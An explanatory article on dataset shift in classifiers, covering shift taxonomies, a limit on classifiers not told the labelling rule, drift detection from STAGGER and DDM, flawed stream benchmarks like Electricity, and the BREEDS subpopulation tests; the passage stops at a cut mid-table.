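# Testing learned objectives when category boundaries are redrawn

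## Three ways in which test data can differ from training data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. In machine learning, the classifier learns its rule from examples. Developers collect the examples, label each one with the correct category, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on further examples not used in training. This accuracy is a good guide to later performance only while later data resemble the examples used to measure it. Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is the general term for a mismatch between them.

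Developers might train a classifier to find harassment on a discussion forum, using messages that moderators labelled under the forum's written definition. Nearly all the harassment in these messages consists of insults and threats. Some months later, users have adopted new slang and replaced some letters with digits, so the usual insults look unfamiliar. A few users have also begun to publish other people's home addresses and invite strangers to visit. The written definition always covered this, but the training messages contained no examples of it. The forum then rewrites the definition to exempt satire, so a cruel parody of a politician that used to count as harassment no longer does, even though its text is the same.

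Accuracy might fall by the same amount in all three cases, but for different reasons. The slang and the published addresses don't change the correct answers, so a model that fully understood the forum's definition could get them right. The correct answer for the parody has changed, so a model would get it wrong because it fully understood the old definition.

### What a model has learned

The labelling rule assigns a label to each input, and the intended category is the one the designers meant the model to recognise. The learned objective is the rule or goal that the trained model actually applies, which may differ from both. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) asked how the objective of a model that is itself an optimiser will differ from the loss function, the numerical penalty that training reduces. A plain classifier has a learned objective only in a looser sense, as whatever rule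 reproduces its decisions.

A proxy is a feature or goal that agrees with the intended one in training but can differ from it later. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a cow detector whose training and test pictures all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. On the forum, the proxy might be a list of swear words. The idea also applies to agents, which are systems that choose actions to earn reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a proxy goal as one that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones.

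Reward models face the same difficulty, except that they assign scores instead of categories. A reward model rates responses by how well they meet a standard. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a proxy for human preferences that supplies the signal for guiding a language model. Developers usually make one by further training a large language model on people's choices between responses. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) says that the reward model infers an overall notion of "goodness" from those choices. Early reward models had narrow targets, such as the usefulness of a summary, but general-purpose ones are increasingly common. If a developer decides that brief answers are better than thorough ones, the same answer should get a different score, and the reward model is in the same position as the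 forum's classifier after the satire exemption.

### The definitions

Write X for the input and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X) describes which messages arrive and how often. P(Y|X) expresses the labelling rule as the chance that a given message carries a given label. If the definition settles every case, that chance is always 0 or 1.

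Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) built the standard taxonomy on this factorisation in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found half a dozen names in use for a single phenomenon, including "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points", and proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between the training and test joint distributions. They defined three pure types of dataset shift.

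In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). Their illustration has a single numerical input, whose values cluster around −2 and 2 in training and around −1 and 1 in the test. The label switches from negative to positive near zero in both, but more of the test inputs lie close to the switching point. The forum's new slang is an example of covariate shift.

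In concept shift, P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes. In the same illustration, the inputs keep their original clusters, but the positive label now applies to inputs in a band around zero instead of to all inputs above zero. An input well above the band changes from positive to negative but occurs as often as before. Some concept shifts happen without anyone choosing them, as when a reader's interests change. The satire exemption is a redrawn boundary, a deliberate concept shift in which a stated definition changes and moves some inputs into or out of a category. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the legal example of a change in tax law that alters which taxpayers count as compliant.

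Prior probability shift uses the other way of splitting the joint distribution, P(X|Y) P(Y). The share of each category, P(Y), changes, while the make-up of each category, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose the phrase "watch your back" occurs in 20% of harassing messages and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of all messages are harassing, a message with the phrase is harassing with probability 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.018), or about 53%. If only 1% are harassing, the probability is about 9%. The definition of harassment is the same in both cases, but P(Y|X) is much lower in the second for a model that sees only the phrase. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that where categories overlap heavily in the available features, a change in their proportions can change which label is most common in a given region.

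So a change in P(Y|X) does not by itself prove that someone redrew a boundary, and neither does a change in the usual scores. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that accuracy and precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the category) depend on the balance of categories. Both can change even if the classifier does not, and this alone can trigger an alarm based on the error rate.

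### Where unseen members fit

The 2012 taxonomy has no entry for the published addresses, a case later called subpopulation shift, in which the mix of subclasses within a category changes while the labelling rule stays the same. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models the data as a weighted mixture of groups, with different weights in training and test. Its broader definition also covers spurious correlations, like the cows and the grass, and changes in the balance of the categories. A change in category balance can alter P(Y|X), as in the phrase example, so subpopulation shift in this broader sense is not always a covariate shift.

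Subpopulation shift with unseen subclasses, in which a subclass has zero weight in training, is formally a covariate shift, because P(X) now gives weight to inputs that had none and P(Y|X) is unchanged. It has a separate name because it tests something different. New slang tests whether a model recognises familiar conduct in unfamiliar wording, whereas the published addresses test how far a model extends a category learned from some of its members to others. The training labels do not determine this, because "insults and threats" and "conduct that makes a person a target" both fit them perfectly, but only the wider rule covers an address. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests image classifiers in the same way, for instance on whether a model that has seen only poodles and terriers as "dogs" recognises a Dalmatian.

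*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes types of drift by whether every input seen so far keeps its old label. If it does, and the new data lie in a region the model never saw, the change is "expansionary virtual drift". If the same input may now receive a different label, the drift is "real". The addresses are an example of expansionary virtual drift, and the parody is an example of real drift. The paper also describes a "zoom-in" case, in which the data concentrate on a region that training covered only thinly. A model can fail there because it learned only a rough version of the boundary, even though the rule hasn't changed and the inputs aren't truly new.

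When test data contains unseen members of a category, it is hard to know whether the labelling rule stayed the same. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) proposes a monitor that compares an older window of data with a recent one and reports which factor changed. When the two windows barely overlap, it reports "incomparable", because no data could show whether the rule has changed. The forum has no old verdicts on published addresses to compare with the new ones. Its claim that they were always harassment depends on the wording of the definition, and a moderator who had always read that wording narrowly could dispute it. A benchmark builder avoids this dispute by deciding beforehand what belongs in each category.

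Oda also argues that telling the types apart is useful in practice because they need different repairs. On artificial data streams in which the rule itself changed abruptly, retraining after each alarm raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. On streams where only P(X) changed, retraining used 2,000 new labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. But the old model was still correct on those inputs, so the small gain doesn't show what retraining would do for a model trained without any published addresses.

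### Disputes over the names

Moreno-Torres and colleagues attached a causal condition to their definitions. Under their definitions, covariate shift arises only where the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Prior probability shift arises only where the label determines the input, as a disease produces symptoms. They defined concept shift separately for each direction, and where the label determines the input, it means that P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. Webb and colleagues doubted the value of the causal condition, because in many real tasks some inputs influence the label, others result from it, and others share a cause with it, and many learning methods use only the correlation anyway. Harassment classification supports their doubt, because the causal direction depends on what the label records. The text determines the label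 if the label records a moderator's reading of the text, but the label determines the text if it records what the sender meant to do. The factors P(X) and P(Y|X) exist in either case, so the condition can be dropped without loss.

A more important disagreement is about changes in both factors at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set these aside because they considered them rarer than changes in only one and "impossible to solve". Souza and colleagues saw no reason to think them rare, since just moving all the inputs in one direction can change both factors. Policy changes seem likely to produce them too. When a forum exempts satire, the correct labels for satirical posts change, and the forum should also expect to receive more of those posts.

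Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to establish a common vocabulary, but inconsistencies remained. One of the definitions of covariate shift they collected has P(Y|X) changing, the reverse of the usual sense. It came from an earlier paper that one of them, Nitesh Chawla, wrote with David Cieslak. Their concluding list also restates prior probability shift with P(Y|X) held fixed, which contradicts the formal definition earlier in the article.

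Researchers who study data streams, where examples arrive one after another, use "concept drift" more loosely than "concept shift". Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, count any change in the joint distribution as concept drift. They call it "real" if P(Y|X) changes and "virtual" if P(X) does, and note that the kinds not called "real" are still concept drift. Their example is a reader of property news who is looking for a flat. A new editor with a different writing style changes the inputs. A crisis that brings more articles about dwellings changes the proportion of relevant articles. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday houses become relevant and those about dwellings no longer are. Only this last change is real drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026)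 also defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution, and adds that its subtypes overlap. In contrast, Céspedes Sisniega and López García (2022), in *Frouros*, a software library of drift detectors, reserve "concept drift" for changes in P(Y|X) and call a change in P(X) "data drift".

"Label shift" is the most misleading of the terms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines it as a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) fixed, which is prior probability shift, but illustrates it with the arrival of a new class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) instead defines it as a change in P(Y) with P(X) fixed. As Webb and colleagues observe, P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does, so label shift under this second definition must be a concept shift. Results on "label shift" or "concept drift" are hard to interpret without knowing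 what the experimenters held constant.

### A limit on classifiers that are not told the rule

Suppose a classifier f is given a message but not which of two binary labelling rules, A or B, applies, so it must give the same answer under both. Let err_A(f) and err_B(f) be the shares of the same set of messages that f labels incorrectly under rules A and B, respectively.

Consider one message at a time. Where A and B agree, f is either right under both rules or wrong under both, so the message adds 0 or 2 to the combined count of errors. Where they disagree, there are only two possible answers and each rule accepts one of them, so f is wrong under exactly one rule and the message adds 1. Averaging over all messages gives

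err_A(f) + err_B(f) = P(A and B disagree) + 2P(f is wrong where they agree)

Better training can shrink the last term to zero, but improving the classifier cannot reduce the disagreement term, because that term does not contain f.

If the forum tests on 1,000 messages and the satire exemption relabels 100 of them, the two error rates must add up to at least 10%. The table shows four classifiers the forum could find in such a test.

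| Classifier | Errors among the 900 unchanged messages | Changed messages right under the new rule | Accuracy, old rule | Accuracy, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the old rule exactly | 0 | 0 of 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Applies the new rule exactly | 0 | 100 of 100 | 90% | 100% |
| Exempts half of the satire | 0 | 50 of 100 | 95% | 95% |
| Exempts all the satire, errs elsewhere | 100 | 100 of 100 | 80% | 90% |

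A classifier that is perfect under the old rule still scores 90% under the new one, but it mislabels all 100 messages that the forum set out to reclassify. The careless classifier in the bottom row also scores 90%, yet it labels all of those messages correctly under the new rule, so overall accuracy does not distinguish the two. None of the four classifiers can label any of these 100 messages correctly under both rules.

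The size of the disagreement term depends on which messages go into the test. If satire made up one message in a thousand, as it might in ordinary traffic, the classifier that ignored the exemption would score 99.9%. Older measures of drift amount to the same term. Webb and colleagues cite Minku and Yao's severity, which is the proportion of possible inputs whose label changes, and a similar measure by Bartlett and colleagues. They object that the Bartlett measure leaves it unclear which distribution of inputs to use when the inputs are also changing, and that both measures assume a single correct label for each input.

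The identity also assumes fixed labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats these as a special case of labels drawn at random from P(Y|X), which allows for noise and hidden causes. If three in ten moderators would reject the majority's verdict on a message, even the best possible answer disagrees with 30% of the labels such a message receives, so the last term of the identity no longer measures only the classifier's own mistakes. With more than two categories, the combined error is at least the sum on the right, rather than always equal to it, because f can be wrong under both rules where they disagree.

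The limit disappears once the classifier receives the definition along with the message. It can then label the parody harassment under the old definition and acceptable under the new one, and both error rates can reach zero. A boundary pair is one piece of content judged under two definitions that give it opposite correct labels. A classifier that ignores the definition gets exactly one of the two labels right in every such pair. Supplying the definition also changes the formal type of the problem, because the input is now a message together with a definition. The correct label for that combination never changes, so a rewritten definition is a new kind of input under a fixed labelling rule.

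## Tracking a changing concept in data streams, from 1986

In the first experiments on changing rules, classifiers took one example at a time, guessed its label, then received the correct label and learned from it. They never received a definition, so a run of wrong guesses was the only sign that the experimenters had changed the rule. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, tested a program called STAGGER under these conditions. They had in mind problems such as weather forecasting, where signs that used to predict rain may stop doing so after a volcanic eruption.

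### The STAGGER problem

Schlimmer and Granger's test uses 27 possible objects, few enough to work through by hand. Each object is small, medium or large, is red, blue or green, and is a circle, a square or a triangle. The learner must decide which objects belong to a category. They first defined the category as "small and red", then changed it to "green or circular", and finally to "medium or large".

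| Definition in force | Objects in the category | Objects whose label the switch changed | Score of a learner that keeps the previous definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and red | 3 | – | – |
| Green or circular | 15 | 16 | 11 of 27 |
| Medium or large | 18 | 13 | 14 of 27 |

The first switch adds 14 objects to the category and removes two, the small red square and the small red triangle. The small red circle stays in and ten objects stay out, so only 11 of the 27 keep their label. If all the objects are equally common, a learner that has mastered "small and red" and keeps using it drops from 100% accuracy to 41% just after the switch. That is slightly worse than a learner that always answers "no", which drops from 89% to 44%.

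STAGGER kept a list of features, such as "red", and gave each one two weights. The first is the feature's frequency among members of the category divided by its frequency among non-members. If 3 in 10 members are red and 1 in 10 non-members are, the weight is 3. The second is the same ratio for the feature's absence, here 7/10 divided by 9/10, or 7/9. To classify an object, STAGGER started with the overall odds of membership, multiplied them by the first weight of every feature present and the second weight of every feature absent, and answered "yes" if the result was above 1.

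The program built combinations of features when it answered wrongly. After wrongly accepting an object, it tried a stricter combination, such as "small and red", and after wrongly rejecting one, it tried a looser combination, such as "green or circular". It dropped a new combination that predicted no better than its parts. If an established combination began to fail, it brought the parts back and searched again, which let it recover when the concept changed.

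STAGGER's accuracy fell after each switch and then recovered, and it ended each period with an explicit version of the current definition. When Schlimmer and Granger gave it more than four times as much training on each definition, it took considerably longer to recover. They considered this realistic because animals also find it harder to revise what they have learned thoroughly. However, recovery time is therefore a misleading measure of how well the program had learned the first definition, since more practice with the old definition led to worse results under the new one.

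A wrong guess can also come from a mislabelled example. In *Beyond incremental processing* (1986), a companion paper, Schlimmer and Granger kept the definition fixed and gave a quarter of the positive examples a random label. STAGGER did not revise its description in response to this one-sided noise, but it was much less tolerant of errors in both directions.

### Forgetting old examples

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, built a family of learners called FLORA that discarded old evidence. FLORA kept a window of recent examples and a description that had to fit only those. A hidden context is something the learner cannot observe that affects what the labels mean. "Mild weather", for example, means different things in Siberia and Central Africa.

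The description consisted of three lists of feature combinations: those that matched only positive examples in the window, only negative ones, or both. Under the first STAGGER definition, "small, red and square" matches only positive examples. The first small red square after the definition changes is negative, so the combination moves to the mixed list. When the last of the old small red squares leaves the window, the combination moves to the negative list, so deleting examples changes the description just as adding them does.

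The hard part is choosing the length of the window. Ten examples after a switch, a window of 40 still contains 30 examples labeled under the old definition. A window of five would contain none, but five examples are too few to learn a definition from. The version called FLORA2 adjusted the length during learning. It dropped the oldest fifth of the window if recent accuracy was below 70% and falling, or if the description had become too long for the number of positive examples it covered. When the description was stable, it kept the window the same length or shortened it slightly. Otherwise, it let the window grow.

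Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA2 on the three STAGGER definitions, switching after every 40 examples. They measured accuracy on 100 separate test objects after each training example and averaged the results over ten runs. Accuracy dropped sharply at each switch and soon climbed back towards 100%. In other experiments with six yes-or-no features, FLORA2 recovered faster when the new definition overlapped more with the old one.

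FLORA3 also stored old descriptions in case an earlier definition came back. When Widmer and Kubat presented the three STAGGER definitions three times in the same order, FLORA3 usually recovered faster than FLORA2 from the fourth period on. It did worse in the third period, when "medium or large" appeared for the first time, because it sometimes brought back an old description by mistake. It typically stored between four and seven descriptions, although there were only three definitions.

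No learner can follow every possible change. If the rule switches at random between "everything belongs" and "nothing belongs" after each example, past labels don't help predict the next one. Theorists therefore limit how often or how far the rule may change. Widmer and Kubat cite results by Helmbold and Long, who measured the size of a change as the probability that two successive rules disagree about a random example. For the first STAGGER switch, this probability is 16/27.

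### The Drift Detection Method

FLORA2's tests for drift depended on its own way of describing a category. In *Learning with Drift Detection*, Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which works with any classifier because it uses only whether each prediction was right. If the rule is stable, the error rate should fall or level off as the classifier processes more examples, so a significant rise suggests that something has changed.

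1. After example number i, calculate p, the share of predictions so far that were wrong, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Record the values of p and s at the point where p + s was lowest, and call them p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start storing examples.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, raise the alarm, discard the old classifier and train a new one on the examples stored since the warning. If the error rate falls back before then, treat the warning as false.

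Suppose a classifier has made 40 errors in 400 predictions, and that this is its best point so far. Then p_min is 0.10 and s_min is 0.015, which puts the warning level at 0.130 and the alarm level at 0.145. Now the rule changes and the classifier starts to get 60% of examples wrong, which is about the error rate after the first STAGGER switch. On average, DDM gives its warning after about 12 more examples and its alarm after about 25, so the replacement classifier starts with only about 14 training examples.

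If the same classifier had made 400 errors in 4,000 predictions, the alarm would have taken about 77 examples to go off instead of 25. The thresholds would have been closer to the old error rate, but a few new errors would hardly have moved an average over thousands of predictions. As with STAGGER, a longer stable period leads to a slower response.

Gama and colleagues tried DDM on eight artificial problems with three kinds of classifier. In one, the inputs were points in a square, and the category was the points below a sine curve until the experimenters reversed every label. A decision tree finished with an error rate of 49% without DDM, about what one would expect after training on two opposite rules, and 8.1% with it. On their version of the STAGGER problem, the tree's error rate fell from 26.5% to 1.6%. A perceptron, a simple linear classifier, improved much less, and DDM made it slightly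 worse on three of the eight problems.

Gama and colleagues also tested DDM on real data, electricity prices in New South Wales, but the evidence was weaker. On the final day, the error rate was 10.4% with DDM and 18.7% for a tree trained on all the earlier data. A day in this dataset has only 48 examples, so the difference was five errors against nine. They also said they did not know whether or when the data drifted.

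### Scoring a classifier that keeps learning

When Widmer and Kubat made one definition gradually replace another, some examples during the transition followed the old rule and some the new, so a separate test set would have had no single set of correct answers. Instead, they recorded whether FLORA2 predicted each incoming example correctly before learning from it, and averaged the results over the last 20 predictions.

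This is now the usual way to evaluate learning on data streams, and is called "prequential" or "test-then-train" evaluation. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes how each example is used first to test the model and then to train it, with the prequential error being the sum of the losses on the predictions. Researchers may average the losses over the whole stream, over a sliding window of recent examples, or with weights that fade with age. Averaging over the whole stream can hide a change of rule. Suppose a classifier gets 9,000 of its first 10,000 predictions right and then, after the rule changes, only 41 of the next 100. Its accuracy over the whole stream is still 89.5%, but its accuracy over the last 100 predictions is 41%.

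Test-then-train scoring needs no separate test set, and the classifier predicts each label before seeing it. But the usual procedure supplies each label before the next example arrives, which a forum can't do if its moderators take a week to review a message. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) note in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems* that detectors based on error rates, such as DDM, also need immediate labels. Since these can be expensive or impossible to get, practitioners often prefer detectors that compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of older ones.

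### Rule changes that leave no trace in the inputs

A detector that uses only the inputs cannot detect every change of rule. Suppose all 27 STAGGER objects are equally common and arrive in random order, both before and after the rule switches from "small and red" to "green or circular". Without the labels, a stream that contains the switch is statistically identical to one that doesn't, so the detector is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case.

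Concept shift with P(X) fixed may be easier to define than other kinds of shift, but nobody can detect it without labels. More data or a better statistical test would not help. Monitoring the classifier's predictions or confidence would not help either, because a classifier that has stopped learning computes both from the inputs. Souza and colleagues make this point against Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who had counted this shift among the easier kinds.

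Some rule changes do show up in the inputs. If the categories move gradually through the input space, a monitor may be able to track the movement from one window to the next, even if the inputs at the end look much like those at the start. The way examples are sampled can also make a rule change visible. Gama and colleagues' version of the STAGGER problem had two colours and two shapes, and half the examples were positive under every definition. If objects within each category are equally common, small red objects make up 50% of the stream under the first definition and about 22% under the second. An input-based detector could detect this switch, but only because of how the experimenters sampled the objects.

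If a forum's operators announce a new definition of harassment, they already know when the rule changed and don't need a detector. The problem is more serious when moderators gradually start to interpret the same definition differently. If users keep writing the same kinds of messages, only new labels can reveal the change.

### The Electricity benchmark

The electricity data became one of the most popular real datasets in drift research. It has 45,312 examples, one per half hour over about two years, and the task is to predict whether the price goes up or down. In *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, Žliobaitė (2013) counted more than 40 drift experiments that had used the data, then tested a rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the previous label.

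The repetition rule was right 85.3% of the time. A classifier with DDM scored 82.7%, and always predicting the more common label, "down", scored 57.5%. Only two of the 12 classifiers Žliobaitė tested beat the rule. Six of 17 results collected from earlier papers also beat it, one of which came from only part of the data.

The rule works because the labels come in long runs. If each label were independent of the one before, two successive labels would match only about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). According to Gama and colleagues, "up" and "down" mean above or below the average price over the previous 24 hours. This probably explains the runs, since a price above that average will usually still be above it half an hour later.

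Žliobaitė then showed how the runs could make a useless detector look good. A simple classifier predicted the most common label since its last restart, and a detector raised alarms at random to restart it. With no restarts, the classifier always predicted "down" and scored about 58%. Restarting after every example made it repeat the previous label, which scored about 85%. In between, accuracy rose with the number of alarms. The alarms were unrelated to changes in the data, but each one made the classifier forget everything except the latest run of labels. If the labels had been independent, restarting after every example would have lowered accuracy from 58% to 51%.

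A high score on Electricity is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has followed a change in how inputs relate to labels, because a detector that raises many false alarms can also score well. The result does not prove that DDM fails to detect real changes, and it does not invalidate DDM's strong results on the artificial problems, where the experimenters knew when the rule changed.

Souza and colleagues found the same weakness in two other popular datasets, Forest Covertype and Poker-hand. They compared the repetition rule, which they call the No-Change classifier, with a combination of DDM and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. The last column of the table shows their accuracy figures after a correction called Kappa-Temporal.

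| Dataset | Repeating the last label | Naive Bayes with DDM | Kappa-Temporal for naive Bayes with DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.33% | 81.23% | −0.28 |
| Forest Covertype | 95.07% | 88.04% | −1.43 |
| Poker-hand | 74.51% | 61.96% | −0.49 |

The task in Poker-hand is to name the type of a five-card hand, such as a flush or two pairs. Hands dealt from a full deck are independent of one another, and the rules of poker did not change during the data collection, so there should be no drift. In the original file, repeating the last label is right only 43% of the time, as expected from the proportions of the categories. The version distributed with MOA, a widely used software package for data streams, has the hands in a different order, and all the apparent difficulty of this supposedly drifting stream comes from that order. Souza and colleagues could not find out why the order differs.

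Kappa-Temporal, which Bifet and colleagues proposed in 2013, measures how much better a classifier does than the repetition rule. It equals (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the classifier's accuracy and b is the rule's. A perfect classifier scores 1, one that matches the rule scores 0, and one that does worse than the rule scores below 0. The best classifier in Žliobaitė's test was 88.6% accurate on Electricity, but its Kappa-Temporal is only about 0.22.

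Souza and colleagues say the measure only eases the problem, since the flaw is in the data. It is also unfair to a classifier that has to work without new labels, because the repetition rule always uses the previous label. They also showed that the choice of datasets can change which method looks better. DDM looked better than a rival detector, CUSUM, on one set of three datasets, equal to it on a second set, and worse on a third.

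### Streams with known changes

To get real data with changes at known times, Souza and colleagues recorded insects flying through an infrared beam. Wing-beat frequency helps to identify a species but also depends on temperature, so they varied the temperature between 20 and 40°C. Most of their datasets have six categories, the males and females of three mosquito species. They removed temperature from the inputs and ordered the recordings so that the temperature changed suddenly, gradually or in cycles. In one stream with sudden changes, the temperature jumps at examples 14,352, 19,500, 33,240, 38,682 and 39,510.

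The distributions of wing-beat frequency for females of two species overlapped by 36% when all temperatures were pooled, and by an average of 23% at a single temperature. A classifier trained on all temperatures together was right 84% of the time, whereas separate classifiers for each temperature averaged 90%. A learner can therefore become more accurate by discarding recordings from an earlier temperature.

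These datasets are much less vulnerable to the repetition rule. In the balanced stream with sudden changes, the rule scores 29%, compared with 74% for the best classifier. But the labels still come in runs. In another balanced stream the rule scores 42%, whereas it would score about 17% if the six equally common categories occurred independently. Souza and colleagues conclude from the baselines' poor scores that such dependence is "underrepresented" in the data. That is fair in comparison with Electricity, but it understates the dependence in some of the streams.

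The same wing-beat frequency may indicate one insect species at 24°C and another at 34°C, so P(Y|X) changes for a classifier that doesn't know the temperature. The species are still defined the same way, and much of this drift would disappear if the classifier received the temperature as an input. In the STAGGER problem, the definition of the category changes, so a small red square that used to belong to it no longer does, and no further information about the square would reveal the change.

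Recent benchmarks have mostly been designed to give experimenters more control over when and how the data change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* inserts artificial changes into seven real datasets, so experimenters know when each change happened and the inputs keep much of their natural complexity. It compares 14 detectors on four kinds of change, each in a sudden and a gradual form, and accounts for the timing of alarms. It also recommends choosing a detector's settings on all but one of the datasets and testing on the remaining one, which makes it harder to tune a detector to a familiar stream.

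One of the four changes is a label swap. In its usual form, as Souza and colleagues describe it, the experimenter exchanges the names of two categories. This changes the labelling rule but not the inputs, so it cleanly tests whether a detector can notice a concept shift. It is a poor model of a redrawn boundary, though, because the same inputs stay grouped together. A learner that had separated the two groups correctly would only have to switch their names, whereas the move from "small and red" to "green or circular" breaks up the old groups.

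According to *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (2026), detectors have to infer drift from a learner's performance because they "do not observe drift itself". The same change of rule may therefore look large with one learner and small with another, and the benchmark is designed to study this dependence under controlled conditions. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* divides a change in a score into a part due to the balance of categories and a part due to the classifier's error rates within each category. The division is accurate for many changes in which only one of these shifts, but when both shift together, the size of each part depends on which one the analyst counts first.

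Two other papers, *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) and *MAcPNN* (2026), treat dependence between successive examples as something a learner should exploit. Both find the usual benchmarks unsuitable for this purpose and build streams with deliberate dependence and known labelling rules. In some of these streams, a point wanders at random through a square, and a curve divides the positive positions from the negative ones. The experimenters change the rule by using another curve or swapping the labels on its two sides. The point usually stays on the same side of the curve from one step to the next, so repeating the last label should do well here too. A classifier's accuracy on such a stream therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of repeating the last label.

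### How much the new labels explain

Better control over the changes does not alter what a stream test measures, because the learner still receives correct labels after the rule changes. In the STAGGER problem, these labels could produce most of the recovery by themselves. Suppose a table has one entry for each of the 27 objects and no representation of size, colour or shape. It starts with the right answers for "small and red" and, after the switch, records the latest label of every object that appears. Any given object has about a 22% chance of not appearing in 40 random draws, so on average 3.5 of the 16 relabelled objects keep their old label, and the table classifies about 87% of the objects correctly.

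FLORA2 came closer to 100% after 40 examples, so it must have generalised to objects it had not seen since the switch. But it generalised from labels given under the new definition, so its recovery gives little information about how well it had learned the old one. The drop just after the switch also gives little information, because even a learner that had learned "small and red" perfectly would get 16 of the 27 objects wrong under the new definition. To find out what a learner took the first category to be, an experimenter would have to keep the definition fixed, supply no new labels, and test the learner on members of the category missing from its training.

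## Unseen members of familiar categories: the BREEDS benchmarks of 2020

The BREEDS benchmarks are tests of this sort for images. Santurkar and colleagues drew all their images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 mostly narrow classes, such as "papillon" and "school bus". Because the training and test photographs come from the same source, a drop in accuracy is unlikely to reflect a difference in how people collected them.

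### Building the categories

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. WordNet's broader categories make poor targets for image recognition. "Umbrella" and "roof" are both "coverings" but look nothing alike. The branch under "dog" is 25 times as large as the one under "cat", so two categories at the same depth can differ in breadth. Some words also belong to several broader categories, which would give one photograph two correct labels. In an earlier automatic grouping based on WordNet, the categories "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet classes.

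Santurkar and colleagues built their tests in four steps.

1. Repair the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract categories such as "covering", moved equally specific categories to the same depth, gave each category a single parent, and removed ImageNet classes that fitted nowhere.
2. Choose a depth in the hierarchy. Each category at that depth becomes a superclass, which is what the model has to recognise.
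3. Pool the ImageNet classes below each superclass. These are its subclasses. Draw the same number of them at random for every superclass, and leave out superclasses that have too few.
4. Split each superclass's subclasses at random into two halves. The model trains on the "source" half and takes its test on the "target" half.

They made four tasks in this way.

| Task | Part of the hierarchy | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Example of a superclass |
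|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | Everything | 13 | 20 | Mammal |
| Entity-30 | Everything | 30 | 8 | Carnivore |
| Living-17 | Living things | 17 | 4 | Bear |
| Non-living-26 | Non-living things | 26 | 4 | Fence |

In Living-17, the model is trained on bloodhounds and Pekinese as examples of dogs, then tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons. For bears, it is trained on sloth bears and American black bears, then tested on brown bears and polar bears. Each training label identifies only which of the 17 groups a photograph belongs to, without the word "dog" or the name of the breed.

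### The human test

A random split could produce two halves that nobody would recognise as the same category, and then we could learn nothing about a model from its failure. Santurkar and colleagues therefore gave a version of the task to paid online annotators. Each annotator saw two unlabelled groups of 20 source photographs, one for each superclass, and sorted 12 new photographs into them. The new photographs were target photographs in the main condition and further source photographs in a control condition.

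The annotators did only slightly worse on the target photographs than on the source photographs. For Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference was within the margin of error. The annotators also did better with the repaired categories than with ones taken directly from WordNet, even on source photographs, which supports the manual repairs. The best model, DenseNet-121, beat the annotators on source photographs in the same two-way format but did worse than them on target photographs.

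Anyone who sees a group of bloodhounds and Pekinese will think of dogs, and most people already know that a papillon is one, so leaving out the names did not make people rely on the photographs alone, as intended. The result shows that the two halves fit a category people already have, not that anyone could learn the category from the source half. The model had no other experience of animals, but it had far more photographs to learn from. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists about 44,000 for training and validation in Living-17.

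The two-way format also makes the test lenient. The experimenters paired each superclass with only three others, picked at random, so the alternative to "dog" was more likely to be a category such as "crab" or "parrot" than "wolf" or "fox". An annotator could sort these photographs correctly with only a rough idea of where the category ends.

### What the first models did

Most models lost more than 30% in accuracy between the source and target halves. The table shows results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained from scratch on each task. Relative accuracy is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer on labelled target photographs.

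| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Relative accuracy | Target accuracy after last-layer retraining |
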